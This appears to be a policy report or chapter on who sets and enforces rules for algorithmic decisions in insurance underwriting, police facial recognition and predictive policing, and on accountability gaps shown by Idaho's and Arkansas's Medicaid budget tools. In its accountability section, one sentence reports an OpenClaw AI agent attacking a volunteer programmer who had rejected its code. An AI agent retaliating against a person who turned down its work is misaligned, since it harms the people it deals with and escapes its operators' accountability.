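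The insurer would then compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for White applicants. It would not need to test further if the difference was less than five percentage points (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2023) or was not statistically significant, meaning that it could easily be chance. A separate test would compare premiums per $1,000 of cover.

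An insurer that approved 900 of 1,000 White applicants (90%) and 336 of 400 Black applicants (84%) would have to investigate further, because the gap is six percentage points and unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller insurer with the same rates, 90 of 100 and 42 of 50, would not have to, because a gap of that size could easily arise by chance among so few people.

Mistakes in estimating race can also hide a gap. Suppose the larger insurer assigns each applicant to the most likely racial group, and that 20% of those it labels Black are actually White, while 5% of those it labels White are Black. True approval rates of 84% and 90% would appear as 85.2% and 89.7%. The measured gap would be 4.5 points instead of 6, and the insurer would pass.

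Five points is a value judgement, like the thresholds that engineers choose, but here a public official proposed the number openly, and insurers and consumer groups could dispute it. The process was slow, and more than four years after the law passed, a life insurer could still file its annual report without showing whether its models treated racial groups differently. When life insurers asked what to write about testing before any testing rules existed, the Colorado Division of Insurance replied with *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*. ResourcePro's *The Colorado Division of Insurance Suspends Certain Data Testing Requirements* explains that the bulletin excused them from describing tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025.

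### New York's circular letter

New York used a faster method. In July 2024 its Department of Financial Services, led by an appointee of the governor, issued Circular Letter No. 7 on the use of AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. The department had published a draft in January and considered comments on it. Locke Lord notes that the final letter does not follow the association's bulletin.

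Alston & Bird (2024) describe a three-step assessment that insurers in New York must document. The insurer first checks whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it must find a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference. Even with such a reason, it must look for a less discriminatory method that would meet its business needs. Colorado's draft test could identify a problem, but New York's last step also requires the insurer to consider a remedy.

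New York mentions several statistical measures but sets no passing threshold, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. In the example above, the Black approval rate is 93% of the White rate, which is above the 80% threshold that American employment regulators use, but the gap between the rates fails Colorado's test. If an insurer approved 10% of White applicants and 6% of Black applicants, the four-point gap would pass in Colorado, but the ratio would be 60%, below the 80% threshold. Few insurers refuse that many people, but an insurer free to choose its measure could pick the one that makes its model look best.

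Under the letter, an insurer must also give specific reasons when it refuses someone or charges them more because of outside data. It cannot withhold those reasons by claiming that its vendor's algorithm is proprietary. The association's confidential questionnaire does not give applicants such reasons.

### Europe's list and EIOPA's opinion

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, classifies systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Its preamble explains that these systems can seriously affect people's livelihoods and, if poorly designed, can lead to financial exclusion and discrimination. Once the high-risk duties take effect, developers will have to manage risks, document their systems and allow for human oversight, and insurers will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

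Car and home insurance are not on the high-risk list, although most countries require drivers to have insurance, and a high price can keep someone from driving to work. In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, issued an opinion on AI outside the high-risk category. It explained to supervisors how existing insurance law applies to these systems and created no new duties. Under the opinion, insurers should match their controls to the risk, with attention to fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight. Where they cannot fully explain a model, they may need other safeguards, such as tighter limits on its use. They also remain responsible for systems that vendors supply. The opinion resembles the American bulletin more than Colorado's draft because it too leaves the insurer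 to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, subject to a supervisor who may disagree.

### Actuaries and model vendors

Insurance relied on actuaries as an unelected technical authority long before machine learning. They estimate future claims and help insurers and regulators judge whether prices and reserves are adequate. American insurers generally must file a yearly opinion on their reserves, signed by a qualified actuary.

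The actuarial profession can hold its members accountable. Actuaries pass examinations, follow a code of conduct and continue their training. An independent board writes standards of practice. Another investigates complaints and can recommend that a professional body reprimand, suspend or expel a member. A client may also sue an actuary for negligence. Under the American standard on modelling, an actuary who relies on someone else's model should make a reasonable attempt to understand it and should disclose how far they relied on it.

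A data scientist who builds a pricing model for a vendor usually needs no licence and faces no comparable disciplinary body. The vendor answers mainly to the insurer, under a contract that may limit its liability. States do license some suppliers, such as organisations that pool insurers' claims data, and commissioners are considering a wider system. According to Mondaq, a working group proposed in December 2025 that vendors register with state insurance departments before insurers use their data or models, and file an annual attestation. By March 2026 the group had narrowed its first step to pricing and underwriting, and preferred to call the scheme a registry (NAIC, 2026). A registry would show regulators who the vendors are and how they govern their models, but it would not place a professional duty on the people who build the models.

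Actuaries are a useful precedent for competence and personal responsibility, but a weaker one for fairness. Their 2005 standard on classifying risks required only that a trait be related to losses, not that it cause them. The Society of Actuaries also judged care management software by how well it predicted cost, not illness. The commissioners' working group discussed GLMs in July 2026, and its agenda listed speakers from three actuarial organisations (NAIC, 2026). Actuaries are well placed to explain the models, but they have no special authority over which price differences society should accept.

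### Insurers' objections to testing

Insurers argue that existing law forbids unfair discrimination, whatever technology they use. At a meeting recorded by NAIC (2025), David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, said the whole industry saw no need for a model law and preferred further guidance. He also asked whether the questionnaire pilot would be mandatory. Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, replied that NAIC had no authority to bind the states and that each would decide whether to take part.

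Existing law applies, but regulators can enforce it only if they can see what a model does. In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, told commissioners that when asked about governance, insurers most consistently answered that a human was in the loop. Most of these answers came in conversation, and he had seen little documentation. This lack of documentation supports the regulators' demand for written evidence. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews show why having a human in the loop is not enough.

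Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups also criticised the questionnaire itself. The fifth draft somewhat limits the work involved by letting examiners restrict their questions to one area and accept answers that an insurer has already given to another state.

A more serious objection is that a racial gap in approvals or prices does not prove unfair discrimination, because the groups may differ in risk. If regulators forced insurers to remove every gap, some low-risk customers would pay more and might leave. Colorado's law allows differences that are reasonably related to losses, and its draft test would only have triggered further investigation. The remaining disagreement is about differences that predict losses but stem from past discrimination, such as worse health caused by poverty. The Massachusetts legislature decided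 the same question in 1884.

Commissioners have not agreed whether to set numerical limits. In March 2026 Connecticut's commissioner, Joshua Hershman, asked consultants from PwC whether rules should specify how far a model may deviate from its expected performance. Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld replied that a single threshold would rarely suit such different uses of AI, though prescriptive rules may be appropriate where the stakes are high. Hershman wondered whether a standard would eventually become necessary. Blumenfeld's colleague Scott Froseth then described a system that scored 90% in a test, and said the errors came from the people who had labelled the data.

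Connecticut has since moved towards stricter rules. Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (2026) reported on December 4 that insurers there would also need ways to halt unauthorised actions by AI. California is at an earlier stage. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) describes a survey of insurers, due on December 30, and an online workshop on December 15 that consumers can join. The state's insurance department will use the results to decide whether it needs further safeguards.

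## Who sets the rules for police use of AI?

In England and Wales, the police forces that use facial recognition have written most of the rules for it themselves, whereas insurance commissioners write rules for the companies they supervise. Data protection and human rights law limit what the forces can do, but no act of Parliament deals specifically with the technology. In the United States, city councils, state legislatures and vendors all make rules, and these differ greatly from place to place.

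Police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition compares a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a shop's security camera, with stored police photographs. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition by March 2026.

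### What the Bridges judgment found

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. The cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all from people the force was not looking for. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was near the cameras twice. He sued, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of five grounds in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020).

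His main argument concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public body may interfere with privacy only "in accordance with the law", meaning under public rules that are clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The Court of Appeal found that individual officers had been left to decide who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. The Data Protection Act and the force's policies required little more than a proper policing purpose. The home secretary's code of practice on surveillance cameras mentioned facial recognition but had no rules on either point. The watchlist categories in one of the force's documents were suspects, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges considered the first three categories objective, but the last could cover anyone who interested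 the police.

The force also lost because its data protection assessment was deficient and because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges saw no clear evidence of such bias. They also accepted that the force had used the cameras proportionately, since the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor.

The judgment required better rules but not a new law. A force's published policy can count as "law" for this purpose, and the judges said it was not for them to decide whether the rules belonged in a national code or in local policies. Police forces could therefore comply by writing their own more detailed policies.

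### The Met's policy in court

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted a revised policy on live facial recognition in September 2024. It allows officers to use the technology in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. The policy sets criteria for watchlists. Before each deployment, officers must assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might discourage lawful protest.

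Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, challenged the policy together with Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. In February 2024 the Met's cameras had matched Thompson with a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Carlo argued that the policy let officers use the cameras across much of London, partly because it relied on "operational experience" to identify crime hotspots.

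They lost in April 2026. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court interpreted "operational experience" as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge rather than one officer's hunch. It found that the policy limited who could be on a watchlist and where cameras could go, which the South Wales policies had not done.

The High Court stressed that it was not judging the merits of facial recognition. Thompson and Carlo had not asked it to decide whether the policy was proportionate or complied with the equality duty. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Under the ruling, the Met may write and change its own rules without a vote in Parliament, as long as they remain clear enough.

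Forces also set their own match thresholds. The Met and South Wales Police use 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, while Essex Police has used 55 on a different scale. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software used by the Met and South Wales. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6. Essex suspended its system in March 2026 because of risks of inaccuracy and bias.

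### Who lowered the database threshold?

The biggest dispute over a threshold is about retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. Each search compares a suspect's picture with about 19 million police custody photographs.

In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review, commissioned by the Home office (the interior ministry), that the facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, through which chief constables coordinate their work, then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed that decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer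 leads. The story became public in December 2025, when the journalists Wilding and Boffey described documents about it in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 such searches to 3,500. According to the council's documents, forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". But a possible match is often wrong, so these figures do not measure how many offenders the police would have missed.

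The forces were trading off missed suspects against false matches, and an insurer makes a similar trade-off when it decides how many claims to question. The laboratory's later report found that at certain settings the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

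Police defend facial recognition searches by saying that software never identifies a suspect alone. They say a trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then looks for other evidence. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

The people meant to oversee the system knew little about it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. But in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before and called this "disappointing". The APCC, which represents the mostly elected commissioners who oversee police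 forces, also criticised the use of the technology without adequate safeguards.

A replacement algorithm was due to enter service in 2026. The Home Office now says that forces can begin introducing it in 2027 and that tests found it unbiased.

### The government's plan of November 2026

For years the Home Office said the existing framework was "comprehensive", as Computer Weekly reported, even though parliamentary committees and former biometrics commissioners called for legislation. It changed its position in 2025 and opened a consultation that December. On November 4, 2026, it announced that it would legislate.

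Under the plan in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use facial recognition only when it was proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning that officers believed wanted people could be in the area. Independent experts would have to test police technology for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and monitor compliance. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would write a binding code of practice in consultation with the watchdog, and a separate code for shops and other businesses.

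The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says that the framework will also cover similar technologies and other public bodies. The department drew on the consultation, a survey of 3,920 adults and a public dialogue with under-represented groups. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the consultation received 1,261 responses online and 588 by email, and that the department did not treat them as representative of public opinion.

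William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards would be in the act and which in the code. Ministers can usually change a code more easily than Parliament can change an act. He also asked how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether each technology was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had seen forces use live facial recognition in different ways.

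The ICO's recent audits suggest that the watchdog will have a lot of work. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO found inconsistent compliance with data protection law at five police forces, with worse results for retrospective facial recognition searches than for live ones.

Civil liberties groups want stricter limits. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called facial recognition "an indiscriminate tool" because it scans everyone who walks past, and said this undermines the presumption of innocence (quoted in Rhodes, 2026, *Sarah Jones sets new Uk Government Facial Recognition Safeguards for 2026*). In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, Liberty asked for legislation to list the permitted purposes and for independent authorisation.

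Computer Weekly's *Civil society* describes the minimum demands that these two groups and ten others published in June 2026. Under these demands, police could use live facial recognition only when there was a threat to life, when they reasonably suspected someone of a serious crime, or when they were looking for missing people or victims of kidnapping or trafficking. A judge or independent authority would have to approve each deployment, and the police would have to show that the person they wanted would be at that location. The government's test is much looser because it requires only a belief that wanted people "could be present". Its announcement also does not promise independent approval before each deployment.

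Parliament has yet to see the rules, which will be part of the Police Reform Bill. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) invited evidence on November 25 on how to govern police technology. In Scotland, by contrast, where most policing is devolved, the Scottish Parliament approved a statutory code for police biometrics in 2022, before any Scottish force had used live facial recognition, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*.

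### The EU's bans and exceptions

The civil liberties groups took much of their model from the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism; and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

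The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. The police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of specific people they are looking for. A British deployment that scans a crime hotspot for hundreds of wanted people would therefore probably be illegal under these rules.

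The Act is more permissive about retrospective searches, which it classifies as high-risk. Once the relevant duties take effect, police will generally need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, except when they first identify a suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. That exception covers much of what British police do with their national database.

The Act also bans software that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that rests on objective facts about a crime. Predicting where crimes will happen is generally legal, because the ban covers predictions about individuals.

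### Oakland and local surveillance ordinances

The United States has about 18,000 police agencies and no federal law on police facial recognition. Some cities and counties have passed surveillance ordinances, which require police to get the elected council's approval before they buy or use surveillance technology. More than 20 places have adopted such ordinances, many based on a model that the American Civil Liberties Union began promoting in 2016. Some cities have banned particular tools. In 2019, San Francisco prohibited its agencies from using facial recognition.

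Oakland, California, has one of the strongest systems. It grew out of protests in 2013 and 2014 against a planned surveillance centre that would have combined camera feeds and other data from across the city. The council limited the project to the port and later set up a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission. The mayor and the eight council members each nominate one of its nine volunteer members.

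Under Oakland's 2018 ordinance, a police department that wants a new surveillance tool must write a report on its likely impact and a policy for its use. The commission examines both in public and makes a recommendation. The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The police then report every year on how they used it. Elected politicians therefore consider questions such as who may search the data and how long the police may keep it. Oakland also banned predictive policing software in 2021.

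The commission can only advise. In 2025 it recommended against a new contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras record passing vehicles and their number plates. The police argued that the cameras helped them solve violent crimes. In December the council voted seven to one to approve a two-year contract worth about $2.25 million, with extra restrictions on sharing data. As an elected body, the council was entitled to overrule the commission, and it had to do so openly.

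### What cities decided about Flock cameras

Flock's cameras have made data sharing a local political issue. The company sells to thousands of police forces, businesses and residents' associations, and police can search each other's cameras through its network. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The office said it was worried about her safety. Journalists also found that local police had run searches on behalf of federal immigration officers.

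Several cities then ended their contracts. Austin, Texas, let its agreement expire in June 2025. Evanston, Illinois, cancelled in August after state officials found that Flock had given federal border agents access to Illinois data, although state law forbids using number plate data for immigration enforcement. Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended its contract that December after Flock installed two cameras without the city's knowledge. Santa Cruz, California, followed in January 2026.

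In May 2025, Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the camera contract. The mayor kept the cameras running under a shorter contract that cost slightly less than $500,000, the amount at which the council must vote. A council that controls only large purchases can therefore lose control of a system that is cheap to continue.

Flock responded to the criticism by pausing its pilot programmes with federal agencies and blocking some searches that would break state law. These changes affected far more police forces than any single city's vote, and Flock could make them without asking its customers.

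### State laws on faces and police reports

State legislatures can set rules for every police force in a state. A 2020 Washington law requires agencies to publish a report before they use facial recognition, and usually to get a warrant before they use it for continuous surveillance. The law's sponsor was a state senator who also worked for Microsoft, which supported the bill. Maine went further in 2021 and banned most government use, with exceptions for serious crimes. A 2024 Maryland law allows police to use facial recognition only to investigate certain crimes, and a match cannot be the only basis for an arrest.

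States have also begun to regulate police reports written with AI. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and most American police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that turns body camera audio into a draft report. An officer then edits and signs the draft. Mistakes matter because prosecutors use these reports to decide on charges, and officers may later rely on them to remember what happened.

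The Electronic Frontier Foundation found in 2025 that Draft One, Axon's AI software for writing police reports, did not keep the original draft, so lawyers in criminal trials could not tell which words the officer had written and which the software had produced. Axon had designed it that way, partly to spare police and prosecutors extra disclosure work. California's legislature changed this with a law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires police to disclose the use of AI in a report, keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, and have the officer confirm that the report is accurate. Utah also requires disclosure and a check by the officer.

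New Jersey is at an earlier stage. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) describes two bills that would have the attorney general study the technology police are using and recommend statewide policies. One bill calls for a rule requiring officers to check AI-written reports for accuracy and completeness.

### Vendors that limited their own sales

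In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, several companies restricted police use of their facial recognition software. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition software. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until Congress passed a law based on human rights, which Congress has not done.

Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. It covers comparing faces in criminal investigations, but police may still use the software to look for missing people. Microsoft still bars American police from using its facial recognition service, and in 2024 it added a similar ban for the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud. Microsoft lost little business by barring police from the facial recognition service, since it said it had not been selling it to them. The moratoria did not stop police from using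 facial recognition, because specialist companies such as Clearview AI and NEC kept selling it.

Axon tried a more formal approach, setting up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018 that included academics and former police officers. In 2019 the board advised that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that use. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, including Ryan Calo, a co-author of *The Automated Administrative State*. Axon paused the project and later set up a new advisory council.

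The 2019 commitment has not lasted either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Axon described the trial as early research and said the technology had become more accurate. It may have, but the company decided for itself when it was good enough. A vendor's restraint can lead to conflict with a government customer, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. It can also protect people when legislators fail to act, but people who rely on a company's promise usually cannot enforce it.

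### Does the technology reduce crime?

The evidence on predictive policing is mixed, and the more favourable results came partly from people with a stake in it. A Los Angeles field trial published in 2015 compared PredPol's forecasts with those of police analysts. Officers did not know which method had chosen the areas they patrolled. The software predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts, and patrols based on its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Several of the researchers had founded or worked with PredPol.

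Independent results have been weaker. In Shreveport, Louisiana, the RAND Corporation randomly assigned police districts to use predictions or continue as before and found no significant difference in property crime. Districts did not always follow the programme, so the trial tested how police used the forecasts as well as the software itself. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 PredPol predictions from 2018 with later crime reports and found that fewer than 1% matched. Patrols may have prevented some of the predicted crimes, but the police department said it had rarely used the forecasts.

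Chicago's police ranked residents, rather than places, by their risk of being involved in a shooting. RAND researchers found that people on an early version of the list were no less likely to become victims than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names and may have used the list to find suspects.

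Forecasts based on police records can also send officers back to places they already patrol. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed this in 2016 by running PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. If officers made more arrests in the neighbourhoods it flagged, the new records would appear to confirm the forecast.

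Live facial recognition is much better at finding people on a list. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the Home Office credits it with 962 arrests by the Met between September 2024 and September 2025, for offences including rape and robbery. The Met scanned more than three million faces in that year and counted 2,077 alerts, 10 of which were false. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is worrying, but ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely.

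Whether it reduces crime is less certain. In a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, police made 173 arrests. The Home Office reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. It gives no figures for a similar area without cameras, so other changes could explain the fall. Some of the people arrested might have been caught without the cameras. Police could test the effect better by listing suitable hotspots, choosing at random which ones get cameras, and comparing crime and arrests per officer in hotspots with and without them.

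### The police case for operational freedom

British police have long claimed independence in operational matters. In 1968 the judge Lord Denning said that no minister could tell the head of London's Metropolitan Police whom to arrest or which places to watch. This independence also protects the public, because a minister who could add names to a watchlist might add political opponents.

Police also argue that they know most about local crime and have to react quickly. The High Court agreed that the public would expect them to use specialist judgement to choose crime hotspots. A rule that listed every permitted location would soon be out of date, and wanted people could learn to avoid those places. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the ruling an "important victory for public safety" and said the force had strong safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal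 challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

These are good reasons to let officers decide where to send a van on a particular day, within limits set by someone else, but much weaker reasons to let police chiefs choose the database threshold. That threshold applies to every search in the country, rarely needs to change at short notice, and determines how many innocent people become possible suspects. Keeping it secret is also hard to justify, since the Met publishes the threshold for its live cameras and still makes arrests with them.

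## Who answers for a wrong decision?

When police software suggests the wrong suspect or an insurer's model flags the wrong claim, someone should have to explain the mistake and bear the consequences. Accountability can fail because too many people contributed to the decision, or because nobody could foresee what the software would do. It can also fail because someone with little control gets the blame, or because secrecy keeps courts and regulators from seeing what happened.

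### Four ways accountability fails

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a computer system that none of them seems responsible for what it does. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists it with three other barriers: treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and letting software owners take the benefits while disclaiming responsibility for harm. Medicare's WISeR pilot, by design, spreads a denial across several organizations. CMS picks the treatments to review, a vendor refuses the request and a regional contractor denies the claim.

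Software that learns raises a different problem. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a learning machine changes its own rules after delivery, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour.

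One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Another is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it err towards false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm. Requiring an expert to check each result would defeat the program's purpose, because it is meant for places without an expert.

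*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can land on the nearest human. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person who absorbs the blame protects the technology. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and managers had ignored a recurring fault with the filters. A doctor who signs a refusal that software has prepared could end up in the same position.

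Secrecy can prevent accountability even when one organisation is clearly responsible. If a vendor treats its formula as a trade secret, or a police force won't disclose its threshold, a court or journalist has little to examine.

### Can organisations fill the gap?

The usual reply to Matthias is that a hospital, insurer or police force chose to use the system and can answer for that choice, even if nobody could predict the particular error. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think existing institutions can cope "deflationists", and people who think the responsibility gap cannot be resolved "fatalists". *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption that technology creates such a gap.

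Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that too many people are responsible, not too few. He imagines a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with him, and the parents may demand an explanation. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. When an automated vehicle crashes, this can include its engineers, testers and users. Each owes a full answer, because sharing responsibility does not reduce it.

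This is a persuasive answer to the moral question, but in practice a patient who may demand explanations from six organisations still needs one of them to be required to reply. Kiener also argues that a person who took due care may owe an explanation without owing compensation.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the last intensive care bed, a machine could spare a person the burden of choosing. But this mainly benefits the decision-maker, and the family of the patient who doesn't get the bed has nobody to ask about the decision.

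*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that the organisation using a system should be liable, but warns that liability comes too late unless it leads to preventive controls and usable evidence. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that effort alone can secure accountability. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they identified 20 conditions that can make it impossible until somebody changes the arrangement. They found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents. An OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, and nobody could identify the person running the agent.

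The deflationist reply fails in a case like that because there is no known organisation to hold responsible. Hospitals, insurers and police forces can be identified, so the question is whether anyone can make them answer for their decisions.

### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. An assessor records each person's needs, such as help with eating or using the toilet, and software converts the record into a yearly budget. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments.

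When Idaho cut participants' budgets in 2011, it called its reasons "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group whose lawyers represented the participants. The participants sued, and a federal judge halted the cuts and restored about $16 million in assistance, Boise State Public Radio (2014) reported.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the errors arose. The state's health department started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many others had unbelievable entries, such as a budget of $24 million, or identity numbers that matched nobody. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total, and one region was badly underrepresented. By the department's own estimates, the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, which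 meant hundreds of people.

Officials could explain the tool's arithmetic but could not say whether the results were adequate. They had never checked how many people received too little, and they had not recalculated the tool each year, although they knew that yearly recalculation was necessary. Participants could get more money only if they needed it for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. Officials gave no reasons for refusals, and hearing officers had no power to change a budget. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. When a lawyer asked a manager how the department ensured that people with nobody to help them could appeal, she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

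The judge found that the unreliable tool arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and so violated due process. The department had to plan regular testing, define "health and safety", give reasons and find each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut. It also had to let participants use the assessment booklet in their appeals, despite the publisher's copyright, because a difference of a few points in the score could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

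The remedy has taken much longer than the ruling. A settlement that the court approved in January 2017 required the state to build a new tool, with a target of 2019. The state chose an assessment whose publisher refused to share the user's manual with participants. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) quotes the judge's 2023 ruling that making decisions with a hidden manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". After the ruling, the publisher stopped working with Idaho.

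In March 2025 Idaho still had no new tool, and in another *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) the judge held the department in contempt. He accepted that it had made serious efforts but was not convinced that it had taken every reasonable step. The department says, in a document from the Idaho Legislature (2026), that it was on course in 2022 until the participants' lawyers raised new concerns.

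The lawsuit has protected participants in the meantime. Each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. But Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) noted that 20 other states and the District of Columbia used the same assessment with the restricted manual.

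### Arkansas's care hours

The Arkansas algorithm that Calo and Citron criticised had a similar history in court. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Justia, 2017), the plaintiffs alleged that the switch from nurses to software cut their hours of home care by an average of 43%. Researchers designed the method, a vendor wrote the software and the state adopted it. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that two mistakes emerged during the litigation: the vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes, and a separate coding error had miscalculated care for hundreds of people with cerebral palsy.

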